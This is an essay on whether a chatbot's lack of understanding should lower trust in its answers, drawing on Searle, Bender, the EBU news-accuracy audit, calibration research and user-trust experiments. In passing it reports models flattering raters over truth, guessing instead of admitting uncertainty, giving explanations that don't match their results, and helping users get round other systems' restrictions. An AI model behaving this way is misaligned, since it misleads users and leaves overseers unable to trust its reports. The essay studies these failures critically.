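People sensibly rely on thermometers, kitchen scales and Searle's adding machine, none of which understands what it puts out. So a machine's lack of understanding alone doesn't show that people should distrust its answers. An argument for distrust has to connect understanding with something that matters to the user, such as whether the answer is right.

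Searle's argument can't show that a lack of understanding makes answers less trustworthy, because he stipulated that the room's Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. Someone outside the room who asks whether the customer ate the hamburger will get an equally good answer in English, which Searle understands, and in Chinese, which he doesn't. Bender and Koller's argument seems to offer more support, because their octopus eventually fails. But the octopus replies well enough for a long time first, and the argument doesn't establish how often such a system will be wrong about medicines.

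### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Acting on a right answer gains the user 10, perhaps by saving a trip to the pharmacy. Acting on a wrong one loses 190, because somebody gets ill. If a source is right with probability p, the average result of acting on its answers is

10p − 190(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0.95, so acting on unchecked answers is worthwhile only if the source is right more than 95 percent of the time.

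Suppose two sources answer medical questions. One is a rule-follower, like the man in the Chinese room, who understands nothing about medicine but has an excellent rule book. The other is an expert who understands medicine well but is usually in a hurry.

| Source | Share of answers right | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower, familiar questions | 98% | +6 |
| Expert, familiar questions | 92% | −6 |
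| Rule-follower, unfamiliar questions | 90% | −10 |
| Rule-follower, unfamiliar questions, with a check | 90% | +6.1 |

On familiar questions, the user should rely on the source that follows a rule book without understanding anything. On unfamiliar questions, the rule book works less well, and acting on the answers without checking them is a bad idea.

The check in the last row subtracts 1 each time, catches 90 percent of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. When it catches a mistake, the user does nothing and loses only that 1. Out of 100 unfamiliar questions, the 90 right answers gain 900, the one wrong answer that gets through loses 190, and the checks subtract 100. That leaves 610, or 6.1 per question. The same check would raise the expert's average from −6 to about +6.7, and it raises the average for any source that is right less than about 99.4 percent of the time.

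The formula has no term for understanding. Understanding could still matter indirectly if it affects how accurate a source is on new questions, how well people can predict its mistakes, who bears the consequences of those mistakes, or how easily a check catches the mistakes. Each possibility suggests a premise that might complete the argument.

### Accuracy on new questions

A pharmacist may know that two drugs interact because the liver breaks both down with the same enzyme. If the liver uses this enzyme to break down a new drug too, the pharmacist can expect an interaction before anyone has reported a case. Someone who has only a list of known interactions can't, because the new drug isn't on it. So perhaps understanding makes a source accurate on new questions, and a source without it can be trusted only on familiar ones.

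In *Situating Search* (2022), information retrieval researcher Chirag Shah and Bender argue that nothing in the design of language models equips them for arithmetic or for reasoning about time. When a model gets such a question right, they say, it has merely happened to put together relevant strings from its training data.

If Shah and Bender were right about arithmetic, models should do badly on sums that their training text doesn't contain. GPT-3 did much better than that on three-digit addition, and later text-only models do better still. But the models trained on New York taxi routes struggled with detours. So what a model learns carries over to new cases in some subjects but not in others. Even if a user accepts that models don't understand, they can't tell from that whether what a model has learned about drug interactions will carry over to new cases.

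Understanding also doesn't protect a source that has learned the wrong thing. In a 2023 study, Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots the same nine questions, five times each, about medical formulas that adjust for a patient's race and that researchers have since debunked, including one for estimating kidney function. All four chatbots sometimes repeated race-based medicine. A doctor who learned these formulas in medical school would make the same mistake, even if they had understood the lectures.

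A high score on familiar questions doesn't show that a source will do well on unfamiliar ones. This applies to experts too, though we have more experience with the limits of their knowledge. If nobody has tested a system on a particular kind of question, it is reasonable for doubts about its understanding to lower our expectations there, but test results are better evidence when we have them.

### Mistakes that people can't foresee

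People have learned to expect certain mistakes from other people. A pharmacist may mix up two drugs with similar names, so a careful pharmacy keeps them on different shelves. A system without understanding might answer a hard question correctly and then get an easy one wrong, and nobody would know where to put the safeguards. In a mild example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then gave a word that didn't rhyme.

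This can matter even if the number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose half the questions a user asks the rule-follower are familiar and half are not. A user who can tell them apart acts only on the familiar answers and gains an average of 3 per question. A user who can't must act on all the answers or none, and acting on all of them loses an average of 2 per question. So the second user should stop relying on the rule-follower, even though both users get the same answers.

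So this premise can justify distrust, but it isn't clear that a lack of understanding is what makes mistakes hard to foresee. Bender gives a counterexample in *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview she published with Costello and colleagues. She is fairly comfortable with machine translation, though she says that a translation system only maps one language onto another statistically, without understanding the text. People can test it on the languages and kinds of documents they care about, and they know some of its weaknesses. It has historically been poor at translating negation, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and it often gets pronouns wrong.

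She contrasts this with chatbots, which she calls "everything machines", a phrase from Gebru. She says calculators and spell checkers have particular tasks and do them correctly (though spell checkers do make mistakes), but nobody can test how well a machine does everything. She is right, and this is a good reason to distrust a general claim that an assistant is reliable. But a hospital could test an assistant on a thousand questions about drug interactions and allow staff to use it only for questions of that kind. The main difficulties would be keeping staff to those questions and making sure the supplier didn't change the model after the test.

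Interviewers have also raised with Bender the common objection that human teachers make mistakes too. She considers this a false equivalence because when a teacher gives a wrong answer, someone can ask where it came from and what to do about it, and those questions have very different answers for a chatbot. This seems right, and Claude's incorrect account of how it adds suggests that asking the chatbot to explain itself is a poor substitute. But engineers can often find and reduce a type of error without knowing why each instance occurred, as long as they have a record of the errors.

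### Nobody to answer for it

If a friend tells you that the last train leaves at eleven, you have your friend's word as well as evidence about the train, and you have a reason to complain if the time is wrong. On some accounts of testimony, this is why we are entitled to believe what people tell us without checking. A chatbot can't give its word, so perhaps its statements don't deserve belief, however accurate they are.

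In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Trust, for Baier, depends on another person's good will, which is why someone can betray it. Immanuel Kant's neighbors, by contrast, could simply rely on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. If Baier is right, most users who say they trust a chatbot merely rely on it, as the neighbors relied on Kant, although many of them may not realize it.

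Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make a related argument in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Unlike liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, bullshitters don't care what the truth is and misrepresent what they are up to. An example is a student who hasn't done the reading and is trying to sound as if he has. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot's text is bullshit at least in a "soft" sense, which requires only indifference to truth. More tentatively, they suggest that because designers built the chatbot to seem concerned with truth, its text may be "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing.

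Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense need not be false, as the passage on Language Log makes clear, so his definition is awkward to use as a warning about errors. The three philosophers accept that bullshit can be true, in an extract that the programmer Willison (2024) reprinted on his blog. A continuation of a text can be likely because it is true, so if people write true things more often than chance would produce, a chatbot may also be more accurate than chance. They add that this doesn't give the chatbot any intention to convey truths, but they don't say how often it will be wrong.

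Others object to the term "bullshit". *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, argues that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent, and that the danger is simulated expertise without logical grounding. In *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender calls "bullshit" a better term than "hallucination" but still too human, since ChatGPT "can't even not care".

A thermometer doesn't care about the truth, but that is no reason to doubt its reading. Indifference to the truth is worrying in people because they usually care about something else, such as a sale or a grade, and say whatever helps them get it. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is whatever its training rewarded, which may have been pleasing the people who rated its answers. This is a good reason to be suspicious, but people can test whether a chatbot gives pleasing answers at the expense of true ones.

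Answerability also affects who pays for mistakes. Suppose the company behind the rule-follower refunds 150 of the 190 that each wrong answer costs. A mistake then costs the user only 40, so acting on unchecked answers to unfamiliar questions gains 5 on average instead of losing 10. The answers are no better, though the company now has a reason to improve them. It can offer the refund whether or not its product understands anything. Refunds work for financial losses but much less well for medicines, because no refund makes up for a fatal drug interaction.

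So a user who trusts a chatbot's answer the way they would trust a person's word is making a mistake, even if the answer is true. The user can still treat the answer as a reading from an instrument, and how much to trust it then depends on how reliable the instrument is.

### Fluent mistakes

When people write confidently and clearly about medicine, they usually know something about it, so readers reasonably take fluent writing as a sign of knowledge. A language model can write fluently even when it gets the facts wrong, so readers don't see the signs that would normally make them suspicious, and they miss more errors.

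Bender and colleagues discuss this problem in machine translation, where fluency affects how accurate people think a translation is. They give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested over a post in which "good morning" had been mistranslated. Unlike a chatbot's text, the post was written by someone who meant something by it, but the police took the machine's words for his. If the Hebrew translation had been gibberish, they would probably have asked someone who read Arabic before acting. Bender and colleagues add that readers may have even fewer clues to a mistranslation in longer passages, where a system can keep up the appearance of coherence.

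In the worked example, fluency would weaken the check. If it reduces the share of errors that the check catches from 90 percent to 50 percent, the result for the rule-follower's unfamiliar questions falls from +6.1 to −1.5. The check has to catch at least 58 percent of the errors to be worth doing. The arrest shows how little effort a check can take compared with the harm it could prevent. The police could easily have phoned an Arabic speaker, but they had to suspect a problem before they would think of doing so.

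Explanations can mislead people in the same way. In the two tasks where Chacón Sartori found that models' explanations did not match their results, he argues that the explanations were coherent either way, so their coherence gave no sign of what had gone wrong. He borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. In his view, training rewards models for text that people find compelling, which favors lovely explanations. He also warns that better explanations could increase the risk of deception. The warning seems sensible for anyone who judges a chatbot's answers by asking it to explain them.

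Of the four premises, this one leads to the best practical advice for users, which is to stop treating good prose as evidence of accuracy and to check answers some other way. But it has little to do with understanding. A human translator who understands both languages can also produce a fluent mistranslation, and a swindler may understand very well the subject he lies about. A machine that understood nothing and wrote badly would be less dangerous in this respect.

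### Bender's conditions for use

Bender does think that a lack of understanding should make people wary, but when she sets out when it is acceptable to use synthetic text, she asks about other things. Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, gave these criteria for a good use:

- Only the form of the language matters, or someone can check the content thoroughly and efficiently.
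- The text's fluency and apparent coherence would not mislead anyone.
- Someone can identify and filter out bias and hateful content.
- The task doesn't require originality, which reduces the risk of plagiarism.
- Someone manages the privacy of any data that users send.
- The developer used fair labor practices and did not steal data.

For safe use, she also wants clear documentation of the training data, thorough tests of the software for its intended purpose, and a version that won't change without users' knowledge. Users should label the text as synthetic, especially if nobody has checked it thoroughly, and a person or organization should be accountable for what it says.

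She then went through possible uses in medicine. These are some of her verdicts on uses by doctors and other staff:

| Use | Can they verify accuracy? | Can they mitigate bias? | Do they have time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcription | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Machine translation | No | No | No |
| Summary of a patient's visit | Uncertain | Uncertain | No |
| General description of test results | Yes | Yes | No |
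| Discharge summary | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

She rejected diagnosis, therapy and answering medical questions as uses for patients. The only patient use she marked favorably was as an interface to a database of vetted information.

A doctor can judge whether a description of test results is correct, but Bender doesn't think the doctor has time to do it. Verifying a summary may mean rereading everything it summarizes, in which case the doctor might as well write the summary. Bender concludes that language models are almost never useful where the stakes are high, because careful checking takes so much time and expertise. In the worked example, checking makes the rule-follower's unfamiliar answers worth having only if it costs less than 7.1.

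For some tasks, answers are much easier to check than to produce. A doctor who can't remember the name of a rare condition may recognize it at once when a system suggests it, and can then look it up in a textbook. Bender's "almost never" also depends partly on how accurate the systems are, because a user doesn't need to check every answer from a source that has passed demanding tests on that kind of question. She gave the lecture in November 2023, and both the accuracy of the systems and the effort of checking their answers can change.

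In the later interview, she recommends machine translation for finding out roughly what documents are about, so that people can choose which ones to translate carefully. This is compatible with her verdict on translation in medicine. The technology understands equally little in both cases, but telling a patient to take the wrong number of tablets could be much worse than wasting some time on the wrong document, and a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't catch the mistake.

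### One answer or a list

Shah and Bender were responding to Google's 2021 proposals for search systems that would answer questions conversationally, as an expert might, instead of returning a list of web pages. They argue that producing relevant and coherent text doesn't make a language model a trustworthy source, even though sounding conversational makes people more likely to trust it. Several of their objections would hold even if the answers were mostly true.

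In one example, a user in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, not knowing that the right number depends on the caller's hospital or insurance plan. Many web pages list a number that "you" can call at any hour, but only the context makes clear who "you" are. A chatbot might give one of these numbers without saying who can use it. According to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), a friend of Bender's who wasn't on a compatible plan waited a long time on hold before reaching a nurse who couldn't help.

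This looks like a failure of understanding, because a librarian who understood the question would have asked about insurance first. But Bender points out that a website that just gave the user links would also have helped, because she could have seen the different plans. A list of links understands no more than the chatbot does, but it works better here because it leaves the part that requires understanding to the user.

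Shah and Bender find three ways that single answers restrict people. First, they seem too final. In 2021, Google could answer a question about the ugliest language in India with "Kannada", which has about 40 million speakers, when it would have been more sensible to challenge the question. That answer was a snippet from a web page, so the problem isn't limited to language models. Second, combining several sources into one text hides how much they differ. Someone facing eviction might want to know about government offices, charities and religious groups, and which organizations are predatory, but a single recommendation shows none of this. Third, some answers are false, and users can find it hard to redirect their search afterwards.

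The worked example counts every answer as right or wrong, so it doesn't capture the first two problems. An answer can be correct and still leave the user worse informed than a list would. An assistant that shows its sources partly fixes this, provided the sources support what it says. Shah and Bender already worried that nothing in the proposed design would ensure that they did.

Shah and Bender allow that a conversational system can help when people know exactly what they are looking for. In an example they borrow from other researchers, someone taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, asks how many drinks they can have that evening. But even with a question this specific, the system might answer confidently and wrongly, without giving the person an easy way to check. Where companies use such systems for search anyway, they want the companies to be open about the systems' limitations, their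 source texts and the commercial interests that shape their results. In a follow-up, *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), Shah and Bender complain that the field is rushing ahead without enough study of what people would use these systems for.

### Judgments Weizenbaum would not delegate

A sufficiently accurate machine or a sufficiently good check could answer most of these arguments. Weizenbaum made a different argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had been disturbed that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a step toward automated therapy, and he came to think that computers ought not to do some kinds of work, such as that of judges and psychiatrists, whether or not they can. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach a correct decision in such a case, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept.

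Weizenbaum argued that a machine should not replace a person in work that involves respect, understanding and love between people. In such work, understanding is part of what the patient or defendant should receive. A patient who tells a therapist about a death in the family may want to be understood, as well as to get good advice. If Searle is right about computers, a program can give the advice but not the understanding. Bender also rejects chatbot therapy, but her table is about accuracy and bias, so better technology could in principle change her verdict, though not Weizenbaum's.

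Weizenbaum's argument covers far fewer cases than the slogan "it doesn't understand, so don't rely on it". It doesn't apply to looking up drug interactions, for example, because hardly anyone needs compassion for that. It is also harder to accept in court than in therapy. If a machine convicted fewer innocent people than judges do, keeping human judges would send some innocent people to prison whom the machine would have cleared, and they could fairly ask what they had gained from being understood. Weizenbaum could reply that a court also owes people reasons from someone who can be held responsible for those reasons. Whether that is worth more wrongful convictions is a moral question that neither the Chinese room nor the octopus argument helps to answer.

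## What shows users when an answer is right, and do they heed it?

Most questions people ask chatbots are not ones Weizenbaum wanted to reserve for humans. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or an election mainly wants a correct answer. They can estimate their chances of getting one without deciding whether the chatbot understands the question, most simply by checking how often it has been wrong on similar questions.

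### Error rates

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of chatbots as a news source, and the BBC led the research. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

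A "problem" could be something other than a false statement, such as a missing source or too little context.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini scored about twice as badly as the other assistants, mainly because its sources were missing or didn't support what it wrote. The four were close on accuracy, with significant errors in 18 to 22 percent of answers. Results depended more on the question than on the assistant. Leaving sourcing aside, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on stories that were still changing. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope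 and also gave the date of his death.

The broadcasters' prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, and journalists may be strict judges of how a machine uses their work. The products have also changed. In the BBC's own results, 37 percent of answers had a significant problem, down from 51 percent in a test six months earlier, and 25 percent had significant accuracy problems, down from 31 percent. These shares fell even though the earlier test used paid versions of three of the assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event that July, still gave the 45 percent figure, which was by then more than a year out of date.

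Newer tests have produced conflicting results. Forum AI, a startup, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so that figure may include grading mistakes.

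NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was more encouraging. The chatbots did surprisingly well on its 30 questions, which were based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently promoted. One story blamed Ukraine for damaging a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. Fact-checkers had already addressed these stories, which may have made the questions easier for a chatbot that can search the web. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, adds that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment.

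These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different questions and different definitions of failure. For the same reason, none of them gives an error rate for chatbots in general. To judge how reliable a chatbot is on drug interactions, a user needs results from a test on that subject.

### Calibration

Even a good test gives only an average. If 20 percent of answers to some kind of question are wrong, the user still doesn't know which ones. It would help if the system gave its confidence in each answer, as long as that confidence meant something. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose two systems each give 100 answers at each of three levels of confidence:

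| Stated confidence | Right answers, calibrated system | Right answers, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 45 |
| 70% | 70 | 55 |
| 90% | 90 | 65 |

The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster. If it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, people can plan around the forecast even though the other 30 percent are dry. Similarly, someone who should act only on answers that are at least 95 percent likely to be right, as in the earlier example about medicines, could ignore any answer below that level.

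Besides being calibrated, a useful system has to discriminate, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The first system in the table gets 210 of 300 answers right, so it would be calibrated if it stated 70 percent confidence in every answer, but that would not help anyone choose among the answers. The overconfident system discriminates to some extent, so a user who knew how much to discount its stated confidence could still learn something from it.

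Language models already compute probabilities, and these can be fairly well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave an answer closely matched how often answers with that probability were right, but the match was worse afterward.

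The result for the earlier version is hard to reconcile with Bender's remark that a correct output is correct "just by chance". If only chance were involved, answers with a probability of 90 percent would be right no more often than answers with 30 percent. The result also complicates the claim in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that a model cannot know when it is "hallucinating". The model's probabilities contain information about when it is likely to be wrong, and a user could benefit from that information even if knowing requires a mind and the model doesn't have one.

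### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

They trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate text. To analyze this stage, they imagine a sorting task. Half the statements in a pile are true ones from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random, such as wrong birthdays. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, roughly,

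share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the pile sorted wrongly

So a model that sorts 10 percent of the pile wrongly will produce falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time. The factor of 2 makes sense because sorting by coin toss gets only half the pile wrong, whereas everything a model generates could be false. The full inequality also has two correction terms, one of which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and the other when the model is calibrated.

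Birthdays are hard for a model to get right because they follow no pattern. If the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, the model has no way to tell the true date from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

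The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and it doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time, so it doesn't support the idea that a model invents birthdays because it is a parrot. A historian who understands what a birthday is can't work out a stranger's either, but the historian can say "I don't know", and so could a machine. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers, decline all others, and never invent anything.

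The second stage of training should teach a model to decline, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that included made-up facts.

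They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" scores 0. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a model that is 20 percent sure has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 9 = −7 points if it guesses, and does better to decline. The medicines example corresponds to t = 0.95, because the loss from a wrong answer there was 19 times the gain from a right one.

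The proof about the first stage is more secure than the explanation of the second, which is an argument about incentives. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, put much of the blame on public leaderboards. But a developer can penalize wrong guesses in its own training whatever the leaderboards reward, although its model might then rank lower.

Chatbots now decline to answer less often than they did. The EBU study quotes tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots declined 31 percent of questions in August 2024 and none a year later. The study itself counted only 17 refusals among 3,113 questions. NewsGuard linked the change to web search rather than to exam scores, so its result doesn't confirm Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Still, users rarely see a refusal, which is the clearest warning a system could offer. When one broadcaster asked why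 NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that the user might have been confused by science fiction films. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, users sometimes don't need to know how confident a model is. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics manuscripts produced by one of its models, some with proofs in Lean and some without. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step by fixed rules. For example, if a proof has established P, and also that P implies Q, the kernel accepts Q. It rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

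A reader of a manuscript with a Lean proof can ignore many questions about its author. The proof is equally good whether the model that wrote it understood the problem deeply or tried thousands of things at random until one worked. Lean's kernel, the program that checks the proof, handles symbols by shape, like the man in Searle's room. It doesn't understand what a prime number is, but it checks long proofs more reliably than an expert, who can get tired.

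However, the kernel confirms only that the formal statement follows from the rules and assumptions. Someone still has to check that this statement means what the manuscript claims in English. Some of Lean's conventions can mislead people, such as stopping at zero when subtracting natural numbers, so that 3 − 5 is 0. A carelessly translated theorem might be easy to prove because of such a convention, and the kernel would accept the proof. Checking the translation requires understanding, but it may mean reading only a page of definitions instead of a hundred pages of proof.

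The manuscripts without Lean proofs still need a mathematician to check the argument, and a polished proof with a gap can look much like a complete one.

Most subjects have nothing like Lean. For news, the closest thing is a link to a source, which helps only if the source supports the answer and the user reads it. Journalists in the EBU study found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers. A 2026 Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets found that only 4 percent of respondents always or often click through from chatbots to the original source, compared with 19 percent for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

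This comparison may make chatbot users look lazier than they are, because the 4 percent is a share of all respondents, and far fewer people get news from chatbots than use search engines. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, though most still apparently go by the answer alone.

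### What readers go by

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge from an answer's wording whether it is right. Participants saw a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model gave its answers, which participants couldn't see. In one illustration, the model's probability is 46 percent and the reader's estimate is 95 percent.

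The experiments involved 301 people in the United States. Some judged GPT-3.5's or Google's PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, most of which were too hard for them to answer without help. Others judged a GPT-4o version's short answers to trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' normal explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. The models' own probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than these participants did. In UC Irvine's summary (2025), Steyvers described this as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

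In the second experiment, the other 179 people read short, medium or long explanations that opened with wording expressing low, medium or high confidence. People trusted answers more when the wording was confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's actual probability, using less confident wording when the probability was lower, people's estimates became better calibrated and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

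So the models had information about their own mistakes that their usual prose didn't convey, and readers used it when they got it. This is more hopeful than the idea that people will believe anything fluent. But the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People who expect a chatbot to be right would be less mistaken on easier questions or with a better model. The direction of the length effect is also more useful than its exact size in 2024, since length alone still doesn't make an answer more likely to be right.

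Users usually can't see a model's internal probabilities, so they may ask the chatbot how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues report that earlier research found such answers less accurate than the internal probabilities. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four language models to predict how well they would do on tasks such as answering trivia questions and guessing the winners of football games. Both were overconfident, and the models tended to stay overconfident after doing the tasks. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If human graders confirm this, a professional appearance is a misleading guide to accuracy.

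### Intelligence, feelings and advice

People might also trust a chatbot because they think there is a mind behind the words. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separated belief in a chatbot's intelligence, such as the ability to reason and plan, from belief in its capacity for experience, such as having emotions or being conscious. In their experiment, 410 participants rated how far a language model had various mental capacities, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing a language model's advice.

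People who rated the model as more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who credited it with more conscious experience took its advice slightly less often, if anything, which was strong evidence against the idea that people who believe a chatbot is conscious are more likely to follow its advice. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the difference. For example, someone who has had many good answers from chatbots might reasonably consider them intelligent and also follow their advice.

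Telling users that a chatbot doesn't understand is an unreliable way to make them more careful. If they take this to mean that it has no feelings or inner life, they may agree and go on following its advice. If they take it to mean that the chatbot can't reason, they may follow less advice, but they would be acting on a claim about performance that is false for some tasks. Searle's argument supports only something like the first reading, because he put no limit on how well a program might perform.

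In an earlier experiment, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn gave people different descriptions of the same chatbot (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 2023). Some read that it cared about them, some that it was manipulative, and some that it had no motives. People who believed it cared found it more trustworthy and thought it performed better. The chatbot was equally reliable in every group, so at least some of their trust did not depend on its reliability.

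### Warnings and wording

A general warning, such as a line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, doesn't show users which answers are wrong. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right and a user gives each a 95 percent chance of being right. If the warning lowers this to 80 percent for every answer, the user is calibrated but has no better idea which 20 are wrong. Wording matched to each answer, as in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, can help users tell right answers from wrong ones. A general warning could still be worthwhile if it persuades people to check the answers.

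Less human wording is another option. Bender objects to chatbots that write "I", and two experiments have tested whether the pronoun makes a difference. In the first, *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States interact with a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered either in text alone or in text with speech. Adding speech made people see the system as more human and rate its information as more accurate, though the information was no more accurate when spoken. Using "I" also raised the accuracy ratings, but only in one of the contexts tested. So a voice seems to affect people's impressions more than a pronoun does.

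Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, compared four generations using the same kinds of variation with 1,530 adults. The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, was consistently less inclined to see the system as human. In the Reuters Institute survey, 17 percent of people aged 18 to 24 used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5 percent in the oldest group. A design change meant to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person might therefore do little for its heaviest users.

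*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing how the parrot description affects people. It randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities than the other groups did. The experiment doesn't show that presenting the models as machines leads people to credit them with fewer mental capacities, or that it helps people spot wrong answers.

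Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, doubt that information is enough. They suggest that people perceive a mind in fluent text much as they see a face in a cloud, and call this "linguistic pareidolia". Knowing that it is only a cloud doesn't make the face go away. Similarly, someone may know that they are typing to a computer and still respond as if it had a mind, as some of ELIZA's users did. Their article reviews other people's research and proposes remedies in design, communication, education and governance, but the cloud comparison is their own suggestion, not an experimental result. People can also see a face in a cloud without treating the cloud as a person. Many users can probably act sensibly despite the impression of a mind, which is what matters for trust.

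None of these experiments told people that a chatbot was a stochastic parrot, or that it understood nothing, and then measured whether they became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They therefore don't show whether that description makes people better or worse at using chatbots. This would not be difficult to test. Researchers could give one group the parrot description, another a general warning and a third the model's confidence in each answer, then have everyone judge the same mix of right and wrong answers. They would need to report how well each group told right answers from wrong ones, as well as how much it trusted them, because a group that became suspicious of everything would catch more mistakes but also reject more good answers.

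### Underestimating a parrot

Kempt and Lavie raise the opposite worry, that people who think of chatbots as parrots will underestimate them and be less prepared for the risks. They add that such people might also see less need to regulate the technology.

The risks they have in mind go beyond wrong answers. A system that can reason through a problem may help someone with a harmful project or help them get around another system's restrictions. It may also produce plans that other software carries out in the real world, and pursue a task at the expense of everything else, even without bad intentions. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a parrot might sensibly refuse its medical advice but let it manage their files, assuming it couldn't do much damage.

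Kempt and Lavie suggest this is possible but cite no evidence that it happens. The effect on regulation seems the more doubtful part. Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a paper about the dangers of language models, and Bender has since called for documentation, testing and someone to hold accountable. Someone can think a machine understands nothing and still want strict rules for it, as people do for cars. But the phrase has spread far beyond readers of that paper, and people who have heard only the phrase may not know about the calls for accountability.
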